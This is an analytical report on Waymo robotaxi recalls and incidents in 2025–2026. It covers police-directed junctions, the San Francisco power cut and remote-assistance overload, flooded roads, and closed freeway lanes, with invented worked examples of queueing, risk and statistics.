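On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed another recall, 26E087, for cars that fail to keep waiting when an officer is directing traffic by hand. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the collision that led to the recall. On 8 May 2026 an officer at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it finished on 6 November.

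In both recalls, a car responded correctly to an instruction to stop, then moved before the instruction had ended. Waymo may have corrected two separate faults or two effects of one weakness. No investigator has found a shared cause. One possibility is that the software repeatedly reassesses whether to wait, based on the current view and its other goals, when it should keep waiting until there is good evidence that the instruction has ended.

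The known causes give some reason to doubt that the two errors are related. At the school buses, a rule about priority vehicles overrode the duty to wait, and Waymo's filing does not mention a blocked view. At the junction, the car lost sight of the officer, and the published accounts do not mention a priority vehicle. Unrelated errors could easily look alike from outside here, because both end with a stopped car moving too soon.

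Waymo or NHTSA could test the shared explanation by swapping the circumstances. In one test, a lorry would hide the bus's stop arm after the car had stopped. In another, the officer would remain visible while an ambulance approached from behind. If cars with both corrections still moved off, the shared explanation would become more plausible. NHTSA could also count the school-bus incidents after the remedy in which other traffic had hidden the stop arm.

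## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, ten days after Waymo filed the school-bus recall, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of the company's cars stood at junctions waiting for permission to cross. This was the opposite of the problem in the school-bus and traffic-officer cases, where the cars moved when they should have waited.

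An electrical fault and fire at a substation at about 1:04 pm caused the outage, according to Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026). The utility, PG&E (2025), reported that about 130,000 customers had no power at the peak two hours later. The outage covered nearly a third of the city. Most customers had power again within six to eight hours, and the last got it back at 4:31 am on Tuesday.

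The figure of 7,000 in many news reports comes from Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). It counts each time a car crossed a junction with dark traffic lights, so a junction that 50 cars crossed counts 50 times. Neither Waymo's account nor the city's gives the number of dark traffic lights.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) in a filing of 30 January that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve the car, which happened at least 63 times according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The authority's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is the number of stops, which averaged nearly two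 per car.

The timeline combines these records with the city's filing, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and the mayor's text messages. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the messages, and Mass Transit reprinted them in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:04 pm | Fault at the substation |
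| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | The outage peaks; Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests to Waymo's remote staff rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and later gets stuck behind a Waymo car |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's co-chief executive about a blocked fire engine |
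| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives most of its reports of stuck robotaxis |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all reported locations are clear |

Waymo suspended service nine minutes after the mayor's text about the fire engine, but it is unclear whether his messages or the company's own monitoring led to the suspension. Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out. ABC7 News' *Videos show Waymo cars stuck at San Francisco intersections* (2025) reported that service was restored as of 6 pm on Sunday. The return therefore depended on power being restored and on a smaller area of operation. There was no public evidence that the cars would handle another outage better.

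### A check meant for one uncertain car

Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and drivers take turns. That rule was not right at every junction, because city officers directed traffic by hand at some from Saturday to Monday and technicians ran several signals from generators, according to SFMTA's *Keeping San Francisco Moving in Challenging Times* (2025). When its software had low confidence that it should go, a car could request confirmation from remote assistance, and it stood still until somebody answered. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early deployment and found it effective in smaller outages.

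Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours, but it does not explain why the requests surged only at about 5 pm. We can only guess that darkness may have made the junctions harder to interpret, since the sun sets just before five in San Francisco at that time of year, and that traffic may have become heavier.

Accounts differ on why the cars waited. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that mobile networks failed and the cars lost contact with their base, whereas Waymo's filing mentions only a backlog of requests. Both may have happened, but they need different remedies, since hiring more remote staff doesn't help a car that can't reach them.

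Waymo said at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its entire fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each staff member on duty. That staffing level is enough only if few cars need help at once.

### 1,000 cars and 20 people to answer them

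The power cut on 20 December caused a correlated shift, a change that affects many cars at once through a shared cause. Dark traffic signals, which a car rarely encounters on an ordinary day, became common for hundreds of cars within the same few hours.

An invented example shows what this does to remote assistance. The average number of staff busy with requests is

staff busy = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per answer / 3,600

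If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds, about 8 staff are busy at a time. If each car sends a request every five minutes, the operator gets 12,000 requests an hour and needs 100 staff.

Suppose the operator has 20 people on duty, more than twice what an ordinary hour requires. They can give 40 answers a minute, so answering each of the 1,000 cars once takes 25 minutes. A car that drives for four and a half minutes between requests then stands still for the other twenty and a half, so about 820 cars are stationary at any moment. Ten minutes after the lights go out, more than 700 cars are waiting.

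A smaller outage would not have revealed this. If only 100 of the cars meet dark signals and the rest operate normally, the fleet makes 2,100 requests an hour, which keeps 17 to 18 people busy. With 200 cars affected, the requests need about 27 people and the queue starts to grow. Waymo's good experience in smaller outages was therefore evidence only about outages that its staff had the capacity to handle.

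Average request rates are just as uninformative. If cars asked for help independently, an average of 1,000 requests an hour would have a standard deviation of about 32, and even 1,200 would be practically impossible. A planner who trusted that calculation would think 20 staff were more than enough. Including the outage in the data raises the average by less than 1%, because six hours at 12,000 requests an hour add only 66,000 to the 8.8 million that the fleet makes in a year. The operator should plan for the highest load that one shared cause could produce, which depends on how many cars the operator has in one city.

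Correlated shift also complicates the risk formula, R = Σ p(c) × r(c), which treats the mishandling rate r as a property of the car and the condition. At a dark signal, r also depended on how many other cars were requesting help. A car handles the junction well if it gets an answer in ten seconds, but blocks it with the same software if the answer takes twenty minutes. Exposure and mishandling rose together, so an estimate of r from isolated dark signals would have been far too low.

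### When a stopped car blocks an ambulance

On 20 December, stopped Waymo cars delayed emergency crews at least three times. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more engines. Another car fully blocked Grant Avenue while crews were responding to a nearby fire.

The city found 42 separate reports of trouble with autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six for the previous Saturday. A fifth of the 42 reports mentioned emergency services. Seven described Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city believes these numbers are too low, because its staff put their work ahead of filing reports.

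The outage also made a stationary car more likely than usual to block a fire engine, because the fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than its daily average. The people at Waymo who might have cleared the car were hard to reach. Dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

A safety case that relies on stopping must show that other traffic can get past, that help will come soon, and that few cars will stop in the same area at once. The power cut undermined all three claims together, so evidence for each from ordinary days would not have been enough. Suitable safety performance indicators (SPIs) would include the number of minutes for which cars block a lane and the largest number of cars stopped in one district at the same time. Counting stops is not enough, because 1,593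 stops would total 53 hours if each lasted two minutes, but 266 hours if each lasted ten.

Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that on 9 January the company refused to tell the CPUC even the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo disclosed the total three weeks later, but the city still lacks the times and locations of the stops, which it would need to plan for the next emergency.

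Experts disagree about the remedy. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal safety regulator, wants the government to make sure companies have backup remote operations, Cyprus Mail reported. That would shorten the queue. In the invented example, however, it would mean keeping 80 more people available for a few hours a year, and they would still depend on the mobile network. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed the human check and argued that the cars could have managed without it.

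The 7,000 crossings seem to support Riggs, but Waymo doesn't say how many of them followed a confirmation from remote staff. It would be more useful to know how often staff told a car at a dark signal to keep waiting. If they almost never did, the check added little safety. But if they did so once in every hundred requests, removing the check would leave fewer cars stationary and send some into junctions at the wrong moment.

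### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about unlit traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region have more evidence for treating an unlit signal as a four-way stop. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said they then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and now sorts problems by urgency.

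Marking the region is the stronger measure because it reduces the load on staff. In the invented example, if cars sent requests every half hour instead of every five minutes, 17 staff would be busy and the 20 on duty could cope. The alert could have brought the suspension forward by 55 minutes at most, because requests rose only at about 5 pm. PG&E had already announced at 3:30 pm that 130,000 customers were affected, and Waymo says it had detected some dark signals as early as noon, before the substation fault. An indicator that counted dark signals per hour could have warned the company while its staff were still keeping up.

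The new instruction also carries a risk, because officers direct traffic by hand during outages. In May 2026 a Waymo car moved off after losing sight of an officer and hit another vehicle. Nothing published links that collision to the outage update, but a human check can prevent that kind of mistake.

No public test shows how the updated fleet would behave in another large outage. After the power cut, safety researcher Philip Koopman argued that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. San Francisco asked the CPUC to work with the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and on exercises to test them. A drill could also send remote assistance a surge of simulated requests, which would measure the queue without blocking a street.

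### Orders to leave an area

Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to order robotaxis to leave or stay out of an exclusion zone. The law dates from 2024, so it was not a response to the power cut. According to the text on FindLaw, officials set an initial duration for each order and can extend it. A company that violates an order can have its permit restricted or suspended, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

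The two-minute deadline applies to when the company instructs its cars, not when the cars leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definition to match the statute after commenters objected that the draft went further. The difference would have mattered on Grant Avenue. The city sent companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 pm to avoid the area, but a dispatcher was still on hold about the blocked street at 5:53. An exclusion order can keep other cars from arriving, but a car that is waiting for remote staff or trapped in traffic may be unable to leave.

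California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists new requirements for a two-way link through which companies must respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds, and for access to a manual override so that crews can move a car themselves. Waymo had received a warning about its hotline six months before the power cut. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and the company acted only after a text from the mayor.

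### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

Three days after the new emergency rules took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco again, in heavy traffic near the Presidio after the Independence Day fireworks. Some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in an online incident register. Waymo blamed congestion. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the dead cars blocked traffic for hours. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the mayor took the matter to the state.

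The disruption again changed conditions for many cars at once, but it apparently did not cause another backlog of questions about dark signals. This time the cars ran short of battery charge, and marking a blackout region would not have helped. A battery reserve based on the average trip has the same weakness as a staffing level based on the average hour, because one traffic jam can drain dozens of cars at the same time.

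Waymo also had less excuse in July, because the date and place of the fireworks were known in advance, unlike those of the substation fire. It could have kept its cars out of the streets around the Presidio that evening, or sent in only a few fully charged ones.

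## Flooded roads in 2026

Heavy rain is usually forecast, so an operator can take its cars off the road before conditions change. On 20 April 2026, two flash flood warnings were in effect around San Antonio, Texas, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. An empty Waymo car slowed at a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, then drove in. The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

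### Detection worked, the response did not

Waymo wrote in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". According to the filing, the defect is that Waymo's cars may slow but not stop on higher-speed roads when they detect a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross. An image detector that flagged the scene as unfamiliar would have added little, because the software had already detected the possible hazard but only slowed the car.

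Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. The designers may have chosen a lower speed as a compromise, because stopping in a 40 mph lane risks a collision from behind and most water on a wet road is shallow.

The extra time from slowing down helps less with floodwater than with a half-hidden pedestrian, because cameras and lidar reveal little about depth. The car's depth estimate may be hardly better at the edge of a flood than it was 50 m earlier. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) adds that shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement or fast currents. A car could estimate the depth from how far other vehicles sink, but if there are none, it should stop before leaving dry ground.

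### A restriction within hours, a remedy still to come

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places in which a car might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. On 24 April its Safety Board decided on a recall.

The recall covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems (ADSs) as they were before the 20 April changes. All of them already had the restriction when the board met. Unlike the 2024 recall over the telephone pole, this one did not include new software at first. Waymo called the restriction an "interim remedy" and said it was still developing the final one.

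NHTSA did not accept the restriction as the remedy. In its 11 May letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA listed the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report describing it.

Little public evidence of a final remedy has appeared since then. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), published on 23 November, still describes Waymo's response to the April incident as tighter weather limits and work on additional software safeguards. The Straits Times reported that the two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November concern closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions a software update after the San Antonio incident, but the filing describes only the narrower scope and the map changes.

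### How a fleet-wide weather limit works

Waymo told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, official alerts and live weather and adjusts its operations in response, but it gave no thresholds. It also said it limits access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. An operator could build such a limit in five steps.

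1. Mark the stretches of road that tend to flood, such as underpasses and low creek crossings, and record their speed limits.
2. Collect forecasts, warnings and rainfall measurements for each part of the city.
3. Set a threshold for each group of flood-prone stretches, based on the rain that has fallen or is expected.
4. When the rain crosses a threshold, remove those stretches from the map that the cars use to plan routes.
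5. At a higher threshold, stop accepting trips and call the cars back to their depots or to parking on high ground.

The fifth step has to start early because cars already on the road need time to return. Suppose an underpass floods after 30 mm of rain, and the operator needs 45 minutes to complete current trips and bring the cars in. If rain falls steadily at 25 mm an hour, another 19 mm will fall in those 45 minutes, so the recall must begin by the time 11 mm has fallen. At 50 mm an hour, more than 37 mm will fall, so the underpass would flood before the last car was in, even if the recall began with the first drop. In a cloudburst, the operator therefore has to act on the forecast rather than wait for measured rain.

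Closing individual stretches of road is quicker, since a car only has to change its route. But this works only if the operator knows where water will collect. In November, water spouted from manhole covers on Oak Street in San Francisco, and a map of low-lying ground might not have shown that risk.

### Stuck again in Atlanta

On 20 May, a month after Waymo introduced the restriction, a downpour flooded streets in Atlanta and an empty Waymo car drove into the water. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a car in water almost up to its headlights. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reports that Waymo later recovered the empty car and that the storm stopped at least one other. The same day, a Waymo car carrying Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*,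 drove through flooded roads several times and then left her stranded.

There are at least two explanations. The weather controls may have reacted too late or missed the streets that flooded. Alternatively, the weakness may also affect slower roads, which would mean Waymo had made the restriction too narrow. News reports give neither the speed limits of the Atlanta streets nor what the software detected there, so the incidents are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

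Waymo paused service in Atlanta after the flooding. It also paused service in Texas, citing only the forecast. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported five affected cities, while AccuWeather and Semafor reported six. AccuWeather's list has Nashville as well as Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. The Dallas pause came three months after service launched there, according to KERA News' *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in Dallas amid weather, safety concerns* (2026).

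Waymo's service in San Antonio had been suspended since before the May storms. Carscoops, a car news site, reported after the recall that it would stay suspended until the software fix was ready. That condition was stricter than in the other cities, where Waymo said it would watch weather and road conditions before resuming. Some of those cities had service again within days.

### A smaller fleet in a record storm

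On 18 November 2026, downtown San Francisco received 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918 and nearly as much as it normally gets in all of November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road.

Cars still got stuck. At about 10:20 am, one stopped in front of the water on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Another sat disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* confirmed that Waymo paused service throughout the Bay Area at around 11 am. The mayor counted at least five stuck cars.

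Reducing the fleet can't compensate for a large rise in exposure. If a storm makes flooded streets 20 times as common and the operator halves its fleet, the remaining cars still encounter ten times as many floods in total as the full fleet does on an ordinary wet day. Waymo's statement also did not include the size of the reduced fleet, so the count of five stuck cars is weak evidence of how well each car handled flooding. Five cars would be 1 in 80 of a fleet of 400 but 1 in 20 of a fleet of 100.

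Service resumed on Thursday. Infobae also reports that some empty cars drove to charging stations on Wednesday night, so a pause in passenger service doesn't always take every car off the street. The car that ended up in Salado Creek had been empty too.

### Pausing too late or for nothing

A weather limit can fail because the operator suspends service too late, and cars enter deep water or block streets that fire engines need. It can also fail because the operator suspends service needlessly, and passengers lose rides that the cars could have completed. Waymo paused service earlier on some occasions than on others.

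| Pause | What prompted it | Cars already stuck? |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area, 25 December 2025 | An official flash flood warning | None reported |
| Atlanta, May 2026 | Flooded streets | Yes |
| Texas, May 2026 | The forecast | None reported in these storms |
| Bay Area, 18 November 2026 | Heavy rain and flooded streets | Yes, at least five |
| Bay Area, 23 November 2026 | The forecast, very high tides and public advisories | No, it began before the storm |

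KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes a December pause that is hard to reconcile with what happened in San Antonio four months later. If the San Antonio warnings were issued before the car reached the water, the rule behind the December pause would have kept the car off the road.

Waymo had become more cautious by 23 November, the Monday of Thanksgiving week, when it stopped service at 4 am after several days of talks with the city. WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that officials had asked residents to avoid nonessential travel. Fewer people would therefore have needed a ride, so a mistaken pause would have done less harm.

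In an invented example for comparing the errors, streets flood on 5 of a season's 60 rainy days, and the operator can choose among three rules.

| Pause when | Days paused | Flood days covered | Needless pauses | Flood days missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official warning is in force | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The chance of flooding is at least 30% | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| The chance of flooding is at least 10% | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

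The second rule covers one more flood day than the first but adds four needless pauses. The third covers the last flood day but adds another ten. The strictest rule is justified only if a day with cars in a flood does more harm than ten days without service. Closing only the flood-prone stretches disrupts service far less than a full pause, so the operator can do that at 10% and keep the full pause for 30%.

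Passengers who drive themselves during a pause can also get caught in floods. On 18 November, firefighters in San Francisco rescued two people whose cars were stuck in floodwater. Needless pauses are harder to recognise than late ones, because a parked fleet has no incidents whether or not the streets flood. An operator can check afterwards which of the stretches it closed were under water and adjust the threshold.

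Each car faces a similar choice when it reaches water. Edward Frazer, a passenger on 18 November, complained that his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling at once, which would resemble the overload during the power cut. Some of the water may have been too deep to cross, but a car that stops for every puddle would behave the same way. Software that simply changed "slow down" to "stop" could make many cars do this. The final remedy therefore has to limit both how often cars enter deep water and how often they stop for shallow water.

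### Lower exposure, same weakness

In the risk formula, the restriction of 20 April lowers p, the rate at which cars meet deep water on fast roads, but does not change r, the chance that a car drives in. Suppose a fleet meets such water 20 times a year and drives in half the time. A restriction that prevents 90% of the encounters leaves two a year, and a car drives in during one of them. Without any restriction, new software that cuts r from 50% to 5% would also reduce the number of cars that drive in to one a year.

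The annual totals are equal, but the restricted fleet depends on somebody predicting each flood. The two remaining encounters are likely to be with sudden floods that nobody forecast, and a car that reaches one still has an even chance of driving in. The operator also has to map flood-prone roads again in every new city, whereas a car that reliably stops at deep water can do so anywhere.

The restriction also makes it harder to show that a later repair works. Under the ISO annex's rule, supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most 5% takes about 60 encounters without a failure. The unrestricted fleet would reach that number in three years, and the restricted fleet in 30. A year in which no car entered floodwater would therefore be evidence that the weather controls worked, but almost no evidence that the software had improved.

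An operator that wants to lift the restriction has to get its evidence elsewhere. It could flood a test track to known depths and send cars towards the water at 40 mph, by day and at night, with and without traffic behind them. Sixty approaches would take a few days. They would cover only the kinds of flood the engineers had thought to build, so it would be sensible to reopen the flood-prone roads a few at a time, starting in light rain.

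## Closed freeway lanes in 2026: restriction, return and second restriction

Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways in May 2026 because they kept driving into construction zones. It returned them in June with new software. By November they were driving into closed lanes again, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from the state's freeways.

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, said that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can be different there. In ISO 21448's terms, closed lanes were therefore a known scenario,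 whose risk a developer should evaluate explicitly before release.

Waymo's chronology of the spring events is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn dates come from press accounts of a second filing, 26E086.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
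| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee starts its review, which leads to a restriction |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall of 3,871 cars |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | The cars begin to return to freeways |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight cars enter closed lanes |
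| 6 November | Waymo narrows its approved scope of operation |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 10–11 November | Waymo adds further limits |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 cars |

Waymo's amended filing, dated 2 July, already describes the summer return, so the return must have begun by then. Some reports put it later. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July for Phoenix. The later dates may refer to rides for the public.

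### From ramp signs to cones

The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have learned of them before any car left its depot. Its first response relied on that possibility. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. According to The American Bazaar (2026), the restriction applied only to Phoenix.

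The committee began its review nine days after the first Phoenix event and one day after the next five. A temporary limit imposed after the 11 April event might have prevented the other five, because cars that share software and a map are likely to repeat a mistake at the next closed ramp. The delay is understandable, since a single car on a closed ramp can look like an isolated mistake.

In the Bay Area, the cars passed between cones that marked the closure of the adjacent lane. Better information about planned closures may not prevent this, because a car can have data showing roadwork ahead and still misidentify which lane is open. Limiting the restriction to Phoenix made sense if the problem was in local closure data, but less so if the software was weak at recognising closures, because that weakness would affect the cars wherever they drove. Waymo has not published a separate cause for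 the Phoenix events.

A passenger, Elliot Slade, described a ride that month in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco when their car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in pursuit. It eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood. CBS News doesn't say whether this was one of the seven cars in the filing.

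### Missing the closure, or choosing the closed lane

In its filing, Waymo attributed the Bay Area events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Because of that wording, outsiders can't tell how many of the seven cars each cause affected.

In an invented example of how the two causes interact, the software chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty. Staying behind a lorry that brakes suddenly has a penalty of 12 points, and moving into a closed lane has a penalty of 10. The car moves over even though the software has identified the lane as closed. If the developer raises the penalty for a closed lane to 100, the car stays in its lane and brakes.

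Better priorities can't make up for poor recognition. Suppose that, from its camera and lidar data, the car calculates only a 5% probability that the lane is closed. The expected cost of moving over is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is below 12, so the car still enters. To keep it out, the developer would have to raise the cost of entering a closed lane above 240. The car would then also stay out of an open lane whenever it calculated a 5% probability of closure, even to avoid an object on the road ahead.

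The June remedy dealt with both causes and also tried to limit the harm after a car had entered a zone.

| Change | What it should do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of construction zones | Keep cars out of zones they used to miss | Closures that look unusual |
| More weight on construction zones relative to other hazards | Stop cars from choosing the closed lane | Zones the car does not recognise |
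| Lower speed when the car may be in a zone | Leave more time to stop for a worker | Cases where the car suspects nothing |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a zone | Make the car respond properly to police at roadworks | Police elsewhere on the freeway |
| Better handling of planned closures by the operator | Reduce exposure | Unplanned closures |
| More remote assistance after an entry | Help the car out of the zone | The minutes before staff respond |

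The lower speed may be the most valuable change for road workers, because a suspected lane closure is enough to trigger it. The stopping formula used for fog, with a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², gives a stopping distance of about 121 m at 105 km/h and 38 m at 56 km/h.

### The evidence behind the June return

Waymo began returning cars to freeways nine days after it first installed the software. The last cars received the update on 29 June, four days after the return began, so presumably Waymo sent only updated cars back at first.

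The amended filing describes what Waymo changed and when, but it contains no test results. It doesn't give the number of closures the new software handled correctly, the miles the software drove or the failure rate Waymo would accept. The earlier version, which NHTSA received on 17 June, was vaguer and stated only that the remedy would improve performance in and around construction zones.

Waymo may have had good evidence for lifting its freeway restriction. Its release process compares new software with targets that staff set in advance, and the company could replay the recorded events and vary them in simulation. The Safety Board had also asked for more information on 1 June before it decided on the recall a week later. But Waymo did not have to convince anyone outside the company, because it could lift a voluntary restriction on its own authority. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis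 that might drive onto closed freeways* reports Waymo's statement that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and informed state and federal regulators.

Road tests alone could hardly have shown much in nine days. Suppose 50 cars with safety drivers each pass two closures a night, for a total of 900 passes in nine nights. If no car enters a closed lane, the ISO annex's rule supports a rate of at most 1 entry in 300 passes. But if the cars all pass the same ten closures each night, and road crews set up new ones the next day, the test covers only 90 separate closures. A badly placed cone that misleads one car will probably mislead the others too, so the safer conclusion is that the software fails at no more than about 1 closure in 30.

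Published accounts mention no cars entering closed lanes in the 98 days between the return and 1 October, which is harder to explain than the events in autumn. At the later rate of eight in 37 days, about 21 cars would have done so. Even if freeway service only resumed on 29 July, and cars that entered the same closure are counted as one entry, about ten entries would be expected, and the chance of none would be around 1 in 30,000.

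Either the count in the second filing starts on 1 October and omits earlier entries, or something changed. The cars may have met more closures, perhaps because of seasonal roadworks or because Waymo had expanded its California service area in August. A later software release may also have weakened the remedy, much as a release in August 2025 had changed how the cars behaved around school buses. If there were no entries over the summer, the June evidence could have been sound at the time but out of date by October.

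### Eight entries before the limits and three after

Some details of two of the autumn incidents are public. On 5 November, three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break. Both dates come from the DMV, as reported in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

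In a traffic break, one or more police cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while someone clears debris or a crash. Hogan admits in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. Rivers reports that the Waymo car drove onto the shoulder, and that officers had to block it with several cruisers before it stayed back. The Highway Patrol told reporters that it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident.

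The June remedy was not clearly meant for traffic breaks. It improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can happen on a road with no cones, where the lanes look open and only the police cars change what a driver must do. The November recall is broader and concerns closed freeway lanes in general. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the cars had failed to identify closures marked by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles.

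The dates and descriptions suggest that these four cars are among the eight in the filing. If so, four others entered closed lanes between 1 October and 4 November. Waymo hasn't said when it noticed them. The recall was supposed to prevent such entries, so even the first one was a reason to doubt the remedy. A restriction that week would have been consistent with the company's quick reaction in May.

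On 6 November Waymo changed its approved scope of operation across the United States so that its cars would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three cars drove into areas that road crews had coned off, Infobae (2026) reports. Waymo then added limits on 10 and 11 November. The company says none of the eleven autumn entries caused a collision or an injury.

### Three failures or one closure?

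It is tempting to conclude from the events of 9 November that the narrower scope was useless or even harmful. Eight entries in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November amount to 0.216 a day, so three days should bring 0.65 on average. If entries were independent, the Poisson formula would give the chance of three or more as

1 − e^(−0.65) × (1 + 0.65 + 0.65²/2) ≈ 3%

Allowing for chance in the earlier count as well raises this probability to about 4%. By this calculation, the result would be surprising even if the new limits had no effect.

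But the three cars may have entered the same closure. If they count as one event, the chance of at least one event in three days is 1 − e^(−0.65), or about 48%. The three cars that entered one closure near Burlingame in the earlier period should then also count as one event. That leaves six events in 37 days and lowers the chance to about 38%, so an event in those three days would still be unremarkable.

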